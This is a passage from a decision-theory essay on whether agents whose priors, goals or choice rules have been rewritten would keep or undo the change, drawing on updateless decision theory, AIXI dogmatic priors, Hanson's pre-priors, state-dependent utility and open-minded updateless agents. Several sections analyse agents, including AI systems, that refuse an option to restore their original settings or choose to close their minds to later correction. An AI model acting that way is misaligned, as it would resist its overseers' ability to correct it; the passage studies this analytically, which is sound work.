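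Evidence can correct an agent in this way without giving it a reason to reverse the rewrite. Suppose someone changes an updating agent's prior from 0.2 to 0.8, and the agent then finds conclusive proof that the attacker is responsive. The agent can see that 0.2 was closer to the truth and still regard 0.8 as a reasonable estimate that turned out badly, as a forecaster might regard a prediction of rain on a day that stayed dry. Before it found the proof, the agent would have expected restoring 0.2 to do harm. Afterwards, restoring 0.2 would gain it nothing, because both priors lead to the same conclusion given the proof. If the evidence were less than conclusive, the agent would slightly prefer the probabilities it had reached from its new prior.

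### When the evidence never arrives

Evidence can correct a prior only if the agent encounters it, and what an agent encounters depends partly on how it acts. Both types of attacker will attack a known non-retaliator, so the agent can't learn from an attack which type it faces. If someone changes an updating agent's probability to 0.8, the agent decides not to become a retaliator, and its probability is still 0.8 after the attack. At 0.2, it would have become a retaliator and found out which type it faced.

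If the agent expected to face several attackers, all of the same type, it might find an experiment worthwhile. Suppose it can bind itself to retaliate against the first of n attackers and then decide again. With probability 0.8 the attackers are undeterrable and it loses an extra 10. With probability 0.2 they are responsive and it saves 10 on each of them by remaining a retaliator. The experiment's expected value is 2n − 8, which is positive if there are five or more attackers.

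*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes experiments look too dangerous to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, updates on what it observes and maximises its expected reward. The construction starts from any computable policy and adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever after the first deviation. If the prior gives this environment enough weight, AIXI will follow the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it observes nothing that distinguishes this environment from normal ones, so updating never makes deviating look safer.

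The problem arises even though AIXI gives the harmless environments a nonzero probability. Two agents that follow the same policy can agree about everything they will see while disagreeing completely about what would happen if they did something else. The frightened agent would refuse an offer to restore its old prior, because it would foresee that its restored self might deviate from the policy and would expect permanent ruin to follow. An updating agent can therefore be as entrenched as one with new goals, at least until something makes it explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration methods such as Thompson sampling can ease the problem. With Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

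### The updateless agent with two priors

Now suppose that someone changes an updateless agent's number from 0.2 to 0.8. It now compares policies by the new number.

| Policy | Value by the prior 0.2 | Value by the prior 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate after an attack | −4 | −16 |
| Hold back after an attack | −10 | −10 |

The change makes an agent that would have retaliated hold back instead. If an attacker strikes and the agent then gets the undo option, taking it would restore the prior of 0.2 and the agent would retaliate. By the agent's present prior, a policy of taking the option is worth −16 and a policy of refusing it is worth −10, so the agent refuses. Before the change, it would have refused the new prior by the same margin of 6, since by the old prior, keeping that prior was worth −4 and switching was worth −10.

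The agent that exchanged its goals to deter attackers is different, because the exchange was the right choice by its old goals. An updateless agent already follows the policy that its prior ranks highest, so it gains nothing by changing the prior unless somebody responds to the prior itself. The change is more likely to come from an accident, tampering or a bribe. A change in the other direction is just as hard to undo. An agent moved from 0.8 to 0.2 becomes a retaliator, values retaliating at −4, and refuses to go back.

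If the agent can observe only the attack, no observation changes either verdict. Both agents accept that anyone who attacks a known retaliator is undeterrable, and that they would lose a further 10 by retaliating. But the agent with the prior of 0.2 still gives a weight of 0.8 to the responsive attacker that its policy would have deterred, while the other agent gives that case a weight of only 0.2. Merging brings together agents' expectations about what happens next, but not the weights they initially gave to cases that have since been ruled out, and an updateless agent still plans by those weights.

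### Soto's argument about trapped priors

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that agents of this kind can get trapped by their priors, since they may start with quite different priors and commit themselves before evidence has had time to bring their beliefs together.

Suppose two updateless agents want the same prize, which is worth 4. An agent that gives way gets nothing, and if neither gives way, they fight and each loses 10. Each starts out 90% sure that the other will give way to a firm commitment. The expected value of committing is then 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, so both commit and both lose 10. An updating agent that saw its opponent's commitment in time would give way and lose nothing. An updateless agent can see the same commitment and still fight, because giving way to committed opponents is the worse policy when judged by its prior.

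Yudkowsky replied that Soto is wrong to picture updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, such an agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to remain ignorant.

The deterrence case supports him when the evidence is good. If every attack leaves unforgeable documents that reveal the attacker's type, the agent can limit retaliation to responsive attackers, like the agent whose refined goals spared undeterrable ones. This policy is worth −10p, which is −2 under the prior of 0.2 and −8 under the prior of 0.8, and both agents prefer it to their other policies. Changing the prior from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore doesn't change what the agent does, and the agent would be indifferent to an option to undo the change.

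Weaker evidence can still justify retaliation, but the prior determines how strong it must be. Suppose a report about the attacker arrives before the attacker forecasts what the agent will do, and the attacker takes the report into account. An updateless agent with a prior of 0.8 that the attacker is undeterrable should retaliate only if the report was more than four times as likely to come from a responsive attacker as from an undeterrable one. With a prior of 0.99, it should retaliate only if the report was more than 99 times as likely. An agent should ignore such reports if it thinks enemies plant all of them, whatever type of attacker it faces.

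Soto accepts that an updateless agent can follow a policy of responding to evidence. The difficulty is that the agent has to decide from its prior which evidence its acts should depend on, and there is no rule for deciding this that is independent of its beliefs. If the decision is bad, the agent cannot use what it later learns to revise it. This seems right, although it is partly true of updating agents as well, since they too rely on their priors to tell them what a report means. What an updateless agent adds is a willingness to ignore evidence that it believes, because it thinks responding would have been a bad policy. (Macé and colleagues let such an agent revise its prior when it conceives of a new possibility, but neither 0.2 nor 0.8 leaves one out.)

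Soto also thinks that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments. That is a good reason for an agent to hesitate before it stops updating. It isn't a reason for an agent that is already trapped, because the average depends on how likely each environment is, and the trapped agent takes those probabilities from its prior. Soto concedes that an agent that aims to maximise expected value from its prior should be updateless.

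### Learning where the prior came from

An agent might discover that it has its present prior only because the prior was useful. MacIntosh, who holds that beliefs should be based on evidence, thinks this matters for beliefs in a way that it does not for goals, because he finds no comparable standard that a useful change of basic preferences would violate. (The contrast assumes that a change of prior is not just a change of goals under another description.)

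Suppose an updating CDT agent deters attackers by giving itself a false belief. Its new prior gives any attack a 1/2 probability of leading to a second strike, in which the agent will lose another 30 unless it retaliates. The old prior gave this almost no probability. After an attack, the agent values restraint at −10 − 0.5 × 30 = −25 and retaliation at −20, so it will retaliate, and responsive attackers stay away. If an undeterrable attacker strikes and the agent gets the option to undo the change, it will refuse, because it would not retaliate under the old prior, and it now believes that this would leave it exposed to a second strike.

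Evidence could still persuade the agent to hold back. The probability of a second strike would have to fall below 1/3, which takes a report that is more than twice as likely if no second strike is coming as if one is. A responsive attacker that foresaw such a report would no longer fear the agent. Anyone installing a belief as a deterrent therefore has a motive to make it nearly certain, and nearly certain priors are the hardest to correct.

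Suppose that instead of a report about the strike, the agent finds its own old memo explaining that it chose the figure of 1/2 to deter attackers. The belief is irrational by MacIntosh's standard. But the agent would have written the same memo whether or not a second strike was coming, so by its present probabilities the memo is no evidence either way. The agent can admit that no evidence supported 1/2 and still assign that probability. If a lack of prior evidence were enough to disqualify a prior, the old one would be disqualified too, since a prior is what an agent has before it takes its evidence into account.

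Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, proposes a stricter condition. He gives each agent a "pre-prior", which includes probabilities for the ways it might have acquired its prior. For the two to be consistent, the agent must believe that its prior about an event would have been different only if the chances of that event had been different. As he explains informally in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a prior must have come from somewhere. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* illustrates the idea with an AI whose optimism setting was chosen by a drunk programmer. Once the AI learns this, it should revise its beliefs to agree with those of the versions of itself that the programmer might just as easily have made.

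An agent that met Hanson's condition could not keep a probability of 0.8 while believing that someone had chosen it by a coin toss that could as easily have given 0.2. It would have to give up the probability or dispute that it was chosen that way. This standard is attractive, but it gives the rewritten agent grounds for reversal only if the agent accepts it, and a thorough rewrite could replace the pre-prior along with the prior. The condition also does not automatically favour the old probability, which may have come from another programmer's guess.

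The effect of the discovery therefore depends on how likely the agent thinks an undeterrable attacker is, given that somebody tampered with its prior. Suppose the rewrite gave the agent a probability of 0.8 overall but left this conditional probability at 0.2. An updating agent that discovers the tampering moves to 0.2. An updateless agent can follow a policy of retaliating if it discovers the tampering, which it values at −4 for those cases, provided that the attacker predicts what it will do after the discovery. Either agent then acts as it would have before the change, without needing the undo option. If the conditional probability is also 0.8, learning about the tampering changes nothing, and an updateless agent will refuse the undo option as before.

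MacIntosh's contrast still has some force here. An agent with a rewritten prior usually still wants its probabilities to fit the world, so it may retain general views about which ways of forming them are reliable, and those views can give it reason to doubt the new probability. The agent that wants retaliation for its own sake need not have any similar view about how it ought to have acquired its wants. Whether an agent can criticize its rewritten prior by its own standards therefore depends on how much of its old outlook survived.

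### Self-doubt

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, shows why an agent should distrust a change like this if it foresees one. In one example, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, an agent's present probability for a claim should equal the probability it expects to have later, so someone who knew they were about to take LSQ would already have to be 99% sure they could fly.

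Briggs limits the principle to agents who are certain that they will update properly on true evidence. Other agents should correct for the error they expect, using the formula

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

where Cr₀ and Cr₁ are the agent's present and future probabilities, and D is the amount by which it expects r to exceed what its evidence will support. An agent at 0.2 that knows someone will arbitrarily set its number to 0.8 has a D of 0.6, so it stays at 0.2.

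After the change, the agent can no longer apply the correction in this way. If it knows its own present probabilities, it cannot consistently assign 0.8 and also expect that number to be 0.6 too high. Taking any doubt into account changes its probability, and it then regards the new number as its best estimate.

How someone alters a belief also matters. In one of Briggs's versions of the example, LSQ works by making people believe in false evidence, such as a voice from the clouds announcing that they can fly. A person who remembers the voice and later learns that they took the drug can explain the memory away, but a person whose prior simply gave flying a high probability has no such evidence to discount.

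Briggs distinguishes incoherence, where an agent's beliefs do not fit together, from self-doubt, where the agent suspects that they do not. Van Fraassen had defended Reflection by showing that anyone who violates it would accept some series of bets that together lose them money. Briggs argues that in this case the bets expose only self-doubt, and that self-doubt can be entirely reasonable. A person who thinks someone may force them to take LSQ should doubt their future beliefs.

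A rewritten agent may likewise recognise that it did not get from 0.2 to 0.8 by updating on evidence. It can infer from this that the two probabilities are inconsistent over time, but not which one to reject. It could return to 0.2 or conclude that 0.2 was the mistake.

Self-doubt gives an agent reason to reverse a change when it can tell which number is wrong but cannot stop using it. A person on LSQ might know that the drug caused their confidence, think it no more likely than before that they can fly, and still feel sure enough to be in danger near an open window. They would have good reason to take an antidote. Similarly, suppose an updating agent discovers the tampering before any attack, and its conditional probabilities imply that it should return to 0.2, but a fault makes it keep using 0.8. It therefore does not become a retaliator and can expect −10. If it restored the old prior,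 it would become one and could expect −4. In practice, it may refuse to do so because it uses the faulty number for that choice too. But correct reasoning from its own conditional probabilities favours the restoration by 6, and the whole gain comes from restoring the old prior and acting on it.

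## The view that the three changes are one change described differently

An agent under attack would undo a mere disposition to retaliate, but it would keep new goals or a new updateless rule. An updateless agent would also keep a new prior. These differences would matter little if the same rewrite could count as a change of goals, prior or rule depending on how it was described. Translations between the three exist, and some are exact.

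### Copying a choice rule with goals

For any policy π, Everitt and colleagues define a utility function that scores a step 1 if the latest act is the one π selects and 0 otherwise. An agent with this utility function does best by following π, however strange π is. Adopting new goals could therefore lead an agent to do anything that adopting a new choice rule could. In the deterrence case, a CDT agent with goals of this kind retaliates because it wants to do what π selects, and an updateless agent retaliates because its choice rule requires it, but an attacker would see no difference between them.

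A change of goals can also be described as a change of policy, since an agent that acts on new goals follows a new policy. Everitt and colleagues treat a change of goals as a special case of a change of policy for their ignorant and realistic agents. Only a hedonistic agent also scores the future differently when it plans a change of goals. An agent that judges an undo option by its current standards is not hedonistic, so this exception doesn't distinguish the two kinds of change for that agent.

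The copied goals are peculiar, though, because they amount to a list of instructions. An agent that has them scores 1 for retaliating after an attack and 1 for carrying on as normal when there is no attack, so it doesn't mind being attacked, whereas an updateless agent with the original goals counts every attack as a loss.

Beliefs can also sometimes lead an agent to the same choice as a different rule would, as in the work of Cooper and colleagues on agents that think they may be simulations. Suppose a CDT agent sees an attack and believes that it may be in a simulation, run by a responsive attacker to forecast what the real agent would do. Retaliating saves the real agent at least 10 if this is a simulation, but loses 10 if it isn't. If the agent cares about the real agent and gives the simulation a probability above 1/2, it will retaliate without changing its goals or giving up CDT.

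### Schwarz's proposal to alter desires

Schwarz gives a more practical version of the idea in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of the logical decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. He thinks a CDT agent with suitable desires would get many of the benefits they claim for their theory. In his blackmail case, Stormy has learned of an indiscretion of Donald's. Donald could expose her as a blackmailer, but that would make the indiscretion public and hurt him more than paying her would. Stormy knows this, so she blackmails him. If Donald were proud enough to prefer ruining them both to giving in, refusing would be rational by CDT, and Stormy would have no reason to blackmail him.

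Schwarz's other main case is a prisoner's dilemma between Twinky and her clone. They get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing is better for a selfish Twinky whatever the clone does. Schwarz then supposes that she comes to care about the clone's sentence as much as her own, so she judges outcomes by the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky does the same and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is therefore never worse for her than confessing, and it is much better if the clone stays silent too.

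The remedy does not help in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz uses a version with transparent boxes, in which the agent can see whether the predictor has left the million. His proud and caring CDT agent still takes both boxes, so it usually finds only the $1,000. He accepts this because such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. He could have extended the remedy by giving the agent a distaste for the smaller box strong enough to outweigh the $1,000 in it. A good predictor would then leave the million. But the agent would need another special desire for each predictor with different habits, and the collection would come to resemble the list of instructions that copies a policy.

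In October 2022 a commenter whom Schwarz calls James objected that patching the utility function this way abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, which leaves no standard for evaluating decision theories. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing a test, and that by his own standard functional decision theory fails all the cases he had described. James is right that two agents with different goals have no shared measure of success. This makes theories hard to compare, but it doesn't show that an agent with altered desires would behave worse or be easier to change back.

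A better reason to distinguish the two remedies is that they lead to different acts in other cases. Suppose the second prisoner is a stranger who will stay silent whatever Twinky does. If Twinky's concern extends to strangers, she stays silent too. A selfish prisoner who follows functional decision theory confesses, because nothing connects the stranger's decision with hers. Twinky would refuse to have her concern removed, since she would then confess and add eight years to the total. The selfish prisoner would lose nothing by going back to CDT, which also tells her to confess.

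The remedies for blackmail also lead to different choices. James points out that an agent following functional decision theory will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Suppose exposure costs $100,000, the demand is $1, and everyone who can blackmail an agent known to pay will do so. Refusing is then the better policy only if fewer than one in 100,000 of these blackmailers would also blackmail an agent known to refuse. A Donald whose pride is worth more than $99,999 to him refuses however many blackmailers would do that.

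### The product of prior and utility

Changes of prior and changes of goals are even more closely connected. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each case by the utility of its outcome, so raising a case's probability has the same effect as raising its stakes. Moving p from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the probability of the undeterrable attacker by 4 and that of the responsive attacker by 1/4. An agent could instead keep p at 0.2 and multiply its utilities in those two cases by 4 and 1/4.

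| Policy and change | Undeterrable attacker | Responsive attacker | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate, p moved to 0.8 | 0.8 × −20 = −16 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | −16 |
| Retaliate, p kept at 0.2, utilities multiplied | 0.2 × 4 × −20 = −16 | 0.8 × 1/4 × 0 = 0 | −16 |
| Hold back, p moved to 0.8 | 0.8 × −10 = −8 | 0.2 × −10 = −2 | −10 |
| Hold back, p kept at 0.2, utilities multiplied | 0.2 × 4 × −10 = −8 | 0.8 × 1/4 × −10 = −2 | −10 |

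Economists know this as the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general form. If p and q are priors that give every state s some probability, then

p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x)

for every outcome x. An agent with prior q and the utilities in the last two factors ranks all acts exactly as an agent with prior p and utilities u does. Bets therefore cannot reveal a person's probabilities unless one assumes that winning is worth the same to them in every state.

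That assumption is often false. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, adapts an example that the economist Robert Aumann put to Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation for expected utility. A woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within the year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together, so she bets on his recovery as if it were more likely than she thinks. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, gives an example in which someone bets as if an event were less likely than they think. They might prefer a dollar if there is no hyperinflation to ten dollars if there is, even while thinking hyperinflation quite likely, because ten dollars would then buy very little.

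One response is that the agent has no "real" prior. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers the view that all possible worlds are real and that probabilities measure how much an agent cares about each. Dai leans towards this view because any starting weights seem arbitrary, and people already accept arbitrariness in what they value. If this is right, an agent that rewrites its prior has changed its goals. MacIntosh's objection to adopting beliefs because they are useful would then not apply to the prior, since nobody needs evidence for how much to care about something.

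A commenter on the post objected that people could then care only about worlds in which everything turns out as they want. The reply was that people already care about other worlds too, and the reason they don't stop is the same reason they don't change their utility function to make everything infinitely good. A realistic agent refuses to score every outcome at 1 for that reason as well. So if priors are a form of caring, an agent would protect its prior as it protects its other goals.

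Some people deny that two descriptions are equivalent whenever they imply the same choices. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts constructivists, for whom probabilities only summarise a pattern of preferences, with realists, for whom degrees of belief exist in the mind and help to cause preferences. The paper defends a version of realism on which many different-looking formulas describe the same mind, including some that replace probabilities with numbers that multiply where probabilities add. But on this view, an agent with state-dependent utilities has a different psychology from one with ordinary utilities and another prior.

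Even if the realist is right about psychology, an agent's grounds for reversing a change depend only on how it ranks its options. If two rewritten agents rank every pair of options alike, including keeping and undoing the change, the two changes are equally entrenched. Both agents in the table above would refuse to restore the original updateless retaliator, and both would put the loss from doing so at 6.

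### Changes that match only for a while

Agreement on every choice is a demanding condition, and most of the translations above give the same choices only in the cases that suggested them. For example, an agent with a disposition to retaliate and an agent with a desire to retaliate respond the same way to an attack, but differently to an option to undo the change.

Two agents that both refuse to undo their changes for free may respond differently to a payment. Suppose that after any attack someone offers the agent 8 to undo its change and hold back. An agent that has exchanged the values of retaliating and holding back refuses, because it values retaliating at −10 and taking the offer at −20 + 8 = −12. An updateless agent with the original goals and a prior of 0.2 compares policies. If its policy is to accept, every potential attacker attacks, but the policy is still worth −10 + 8 = −2. A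 policy of refusing is worth −4, so the agent accepts. Both changes are entrenched on the merits, but the updateless agent will undo its change for anything over 6, while the agent with new goals requires more than 10.

The two agents in the table can also respond differently to new information about the odds. Suppose both update, both can still bind themselves to retaliate, and a source they trust announces that one attacker in five is undeterrable. The agent that had moved to 0.8 moves back to 0.2 and becomes a retaliator. It is indifferent to restoring its old prior, because it would reach the same probability either way. The other agent's probability was 0.2 all along, so the announcement changes nothing for it. It still values being a retaliator at −16 and refuses to have its old utilities back.

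Tsakas uses the same kind of outside information to infer the wife's true probability. Suppose her husband is in a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no further stake in whether he got the placebo, so her bets on that reveal her beliefs. Say she puts the chance that he got it at 1/4 if he recovers and 9/16 if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average 1/2, so she must give recovery a probability of 1/5. The chance that he both recovers and got the placebo is 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. Dividing by the 1/2 chance of getting the placebo gives a 1/10 chance of recovery on it. If the placebo does nothing, that is her original 10%.

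The method assumes that she has no stake in the drug itself, and Tsakas grants that choices cannot test this. Someone who thinks the three changes are one could say that her utilities also vary with the drug. So the prior and the utilities can be told apart only if there is a limit on how freely utilities can vary. Without one, another adjustment could explain any new choice.

Prior and utility also separate when an agent can influence which state obtains. Suppose the agent cannot bind itself to retaliate, but can turn an undeterrable attacker into a responsive one. Both types attack an agent that holds back, so an agent with a prior of 0.8 and the original utilities expects −10 either way and sees no point in doing it. The agent with multiplied utilities values the same loss at −2.5 if the attacker is responsive, so it gains 7.5. (The difference disappears if its multiplier depends on what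 the attacker was originally, which the agent cannot influence.)

Baccelli quotes Drèze and Rustichini, who held that only this kind of influence over the state allows probabilities and state-dependent utilities to be identified separately. He argues that this is too strong, because choices can sometimes identify the beliefs of agents that do not maximise expected utility with a single prior, such as cautious agents that judge each act by the least favourable of several priors. He agrees that the two still cannot be identified separately for an ordinary expected utility maximiser with no influence over the state.

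### Weights across worlds and rankings within them

Some changes of goals have no equivalent change of prior. Multiplying all the utilities in a world by a positive number makes that world count for more or less in the agent's decisions, as changing its probability would. But it cannot reverse the order of two outcomes in the same world. If −10 is better than −20, then multiplying both by four leaves −40 better than −80. If an agent swaps the values of retaliating and holding back, no change of prior is equivalent, because reversing their order would require a negative probability.

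*Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* uses a biased coin to illustrate the difference between weighting a world and wanting it. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a person can be described as caring nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads as about what happens if it lands tails. They would rather be promised a dollar if it lands heads than a dollar if it lands tails, but they need not want heads. Wanting heads would mean adding a fixed bonus to every outcome in the heads worlds, which affects only choices that could influence the coin.

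Evidence treats weights and rankings differently, whichever names they go by. When an updating agent observes something, it discards the worlds that the observation rules out, and the weight on those worlds goes with them. The order of outcomes within the remaining worlds stays as it was. After an attack on a known retaliator, only worlds with an undeterrable attacker remain:

| What the agent changed | Hold back | Retaliate |
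|---|---|---|
| Prior, from 0.2 to 0.8 | −10 | −20 |
| Utilities, multiplied by 4 and 1/4 | −40 | −80 |
| Utilities, with the two values exchanged | −20 | −10 |

The agents in the first two rows do not retaliate if they are free to choose. Each would do the same with its old prior or utilities, so neither has a reason to take or refuse an undo option. The second agent has changed its goals in the ordinary sense, but evidence has made that change irrelevant, as it can with a change of prior. Only the agent in the last row will retaliate and has grounds to refuse the undo option.

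Weights still matter to an updating agent when the remaining worlds favour different acts. For example, the agent that retaliated for fear of a second strike could have reached the same decision by keeping its old beliefs and caring enormously about the second-strike worlds. In either case, a report that ruled out those worlds would have ended the effect on its decision.

An updateless agent doesn't discard the worlds that its evidence rules out. Becoming updateless need not change an agent's weights or rankings, only whether its weights on those worlds still count. An agent can still care about a world after learning that it isn't in it, which is why Dai finds that treating probabilities as degrees of caring fits well with updateless choice.

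For such an agent, a change of weights can be as hard to undo as a change of rankings, but it still can't have all the same effects. Suppose attackers lose the ability to predict the agent before making any forecasts, and now attack regardless of its policy. Under the agent's original goals, retaliating is then worse by 10 in every world, so an updateless agent with those goals doesn't retaliate, whatever positive weights it gives the worlds. An agent that has swapped the two values still retaliates and would refuse to change back.

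## The view that an agent can keep grounds for reversing itself

New goals, a new updateless choice rule and an updateless agent's new prior can all become entrenched, because the agent judges each change by standards that the change produced. Some researchers have proposed agents whose standards include conditions for reconsidering their goals, prior or choice rule. Macé, Clifton and Kollin want updateless agents to revise the prior they plan from when they discover that it left something out. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests building AI systems that defer to the conclusions people would reach on reflection about priors and decision theory as well as values.

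### Closed and open minds

An agent may fail to conceive of a possibility, which is different from being unsure about it. For example, someone playing a board game may discover halfway through a rule they had never thought of. This is a special problem for an updateless agent, which may already have committed to a policy it would have had reason to avoid if it had thought of the possibility. Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems will be in this position because of commitment races, in which each agent tries to commit before its rivals do. The earlier an agent commits, the less time it has to notice possibilities missing from its prior.

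A closed-minded updateless agent ignores awareness growth and carries on with its plan. Sometimes it can't, because a newly discovered rule forbids the act it had planned. It then needs a fallback, such as the nearest policy that the rule allows.

An open-minded agent sets a new prior over the enlarged range of possibilities, choosing the one it now thinks it should have had at the start. It then follows the policy that looks best from that prior, out of those consistent with what it has already done. This differs from updating, because the agent asks what it should have believed before making any observations.

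### Alice and the predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate the proposal with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve or dare. A predictor perfectly predicts how Alice will respond to either move, then moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and they crash. A normal predictor dares if it expects Alice to swerve in response, and swerves if it expects her to dare regardless. A crazy predictor always dares. The prior probability that the predictor is crazy is p.

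| Alice's policy | Normal predictor (probability 1 − p) | Crazy predictor (probability p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | predictor swerves: 0 | crash: −10 | −10p |
| Swerve when dared | predictor dares: −1 | predictor dares: −1 | −1 |

Always daring is the better policy if p is below 1/10. The crazy predictor corresponds to the undeterrable attacker in the deterrence case, where the threshold is 0.5.

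Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She expects a payoff of 0 from always daring, so she adopts that policy. Then the predictor dares, and she realizes that a predictor could be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares and they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what p should have been. For simplicity, Macé and colleagues suppose she believes in dividing probability equally among the possibilities she knows of. She then sets p at 1/2, values always daring at −5, and swerves.

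If she had instead settled on 0.05, she would value always daring at −0.5 and would dare, even though the predictor has already dared and she will crash. An updating CDT agent would swerve whatever its prior, because swerving gives it −1 and crashing gives it −10. So an open-minded agent is still updateless and can make threats that would harm it if carried out.

In the deterrence case, an agent can undo some changes of prior by the same reasoning. Suppose an accident makes an updateless agent forget that undeterrable attackers are possible. It now values retaliating at 0 and becomes a retaliator. When it is attacked, it realises that it had left out this possibility. If its principles for setting priors give undeterrable attackers a probability of 0.8, retaliating is worth −16 and it holds back. It then has grounds on the merits for abandoning the altered prior, which was a mistake by its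 own principles. If its principles give a probability of 0.2, it retaliates as planned.

An agent whose prior someone has moved from 0.2 to 0.8 would need to be open-minded in a wider sense to reverse the change by its own standards, since neither prior leaves out a possibility. A co-author of the proposal, commenting on Demski's essay *In defense of open-minded UDT*, explains that the original idea also allowed agents to revise their priors after reflecting on the principles for setting them. If the agent discovered a better principle that recommended 0.2, it would have grounds to go back, unless the change had also altered how it judges such principles.

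### Exploiting an open mind

A normal predictor can exploit open-mindedness. Suppose Alice would set p at 1/2 as soon as she thought of crazy predictors. A normal predictor can foresee that daring will make her think of them and swerve, so it dares, and Alice gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent does best by making it aware of something, and the agent's new policy then does worse against that opponent than its old one would have. In the deterrence case, a responsive attacker could exploit an agent that had forgotten about undeterrable attackers and would set their probability at 0.8 once reminded. The attack would remind the agent, which would then hold back and lose 10, whereas a closed-minded agent would have lost nothing.

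Macé and colleagues also describe an unexploitable version of open-mindedness. Such an agent revises its policy after awareness growth unless that would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before. Here it would keep daring. Normal predictors would leave it alone, but it would crash into crazy ones, and by the revised prior of 1/2 its policy is worth −5 instead of −1. No agent can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version because they think the other gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

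Their choice is easier to accept if we compare Alice with someone who knew about crazy predictors from the start and set p at 1/2. That person would also swerve when dared, and a normal predictor would take advantage of her in the same way. The policy that makes Alice lose to the normal predictor also keeps her from crashing with crazy ones, and by her revised prior that benefit outweighs the loss.

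The comparison assumes that Alice's revised prior doesn't depend on who drew her attention to the possibility. But an opponent might behave strangely just to make her take strange opponents seriously. If she gave crazy predictors a high probability because she had just seen what looked like one, opponents could race to shape her prior much as they race to make commitments. Under the proposal, she uses the probability she should have assigned at the start, but that protects her only if she can work out what it was.

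### Would the agent keep its mind open?

An open-minded agent might choose to close its mind. According to Macé and colleagues, at least one of three conditions must hold for it to want to:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse.
- Others treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently, for example because a closed-minded policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

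In the deterrence case, whether the agent should stay open depends on whether it trusts its later conclusions. Suppose an updateless agent expects further reflection on how to set priors to lead it to a p of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Responsive attackers can predict which it will be. If the agent trusts its future reflection, staying open is worth 0.5 × −4 + 0.5 × −10 = −7, since it will retaliate only if it settles on 0.2. Committing now to retaliate is worth 0.5 × −4 + 0.5 × −16 = −10, and committing now to hold back is also worth −10. Such an agent should therefore stay open.

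If the agent is instead confident that 0.2 is right and that reflection may mislead it, staying open is still worth −7, but committing itself to retaliating is worth −4. It would give up as much as 3 to make that commitment. An agent given a wrong but confident prior may therefore get rid of the openness that would have corrected that prior.

An agent that is sure it has considered every possibility has no reason of its own to value staying open to new ones, and would give up that openness for even a small advantage. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models how agents learn what causes what, describes this fault in the usual kind of learner. Such a learner remains certain that the truth is among the models it currently considers, however often surprises have forced it to abandon its beliefs. The paper adds an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete but does not know which models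 are missing. If it knew, it could give them some probability. Macé and colleagues say that a full account of when an agent would close its mind needs something similar, a model of what the agent believes about its own later beliefs.

The proposal makes only the prior revisable and leaves open whether agents should be open-minded about their values too. Alice's utility function and her updateless choice rule stay the same, so an agent that had swapped the values of retaliating and holding back would still refuse to swap them back. Extending the proposal to values would require principles about what the agent should have wanted, and the agent would have to care about following them, not just recognise them (MacIntosh's point about objective values).

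### The prior an agent should have had

Philosophers had already considered the idea of acting on a plan that one would have chosen at the start. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one after another. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. She would have done much better if she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces.

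Meacham proposes "cohesive decision theory", which tells agents to choose the acts they would have bound themselves to choose, even if they have no means of binding themselves. It ranks each strategy S, which covers every decision the agent might face, by

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : S) is the initial probability of w if the agent follows S, and iu(w) is the initial utility of w.

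Because this version uses initial utilities, a later change of goals doesn't affect what the agent should do. For example, one agent accidentally swapped the values of retaliating and holding back when p was 0.9. Holding back is worth −10 and retaliating −18 by its initial utilities, so under cohesive decision theory it should hold back despite its new goals.

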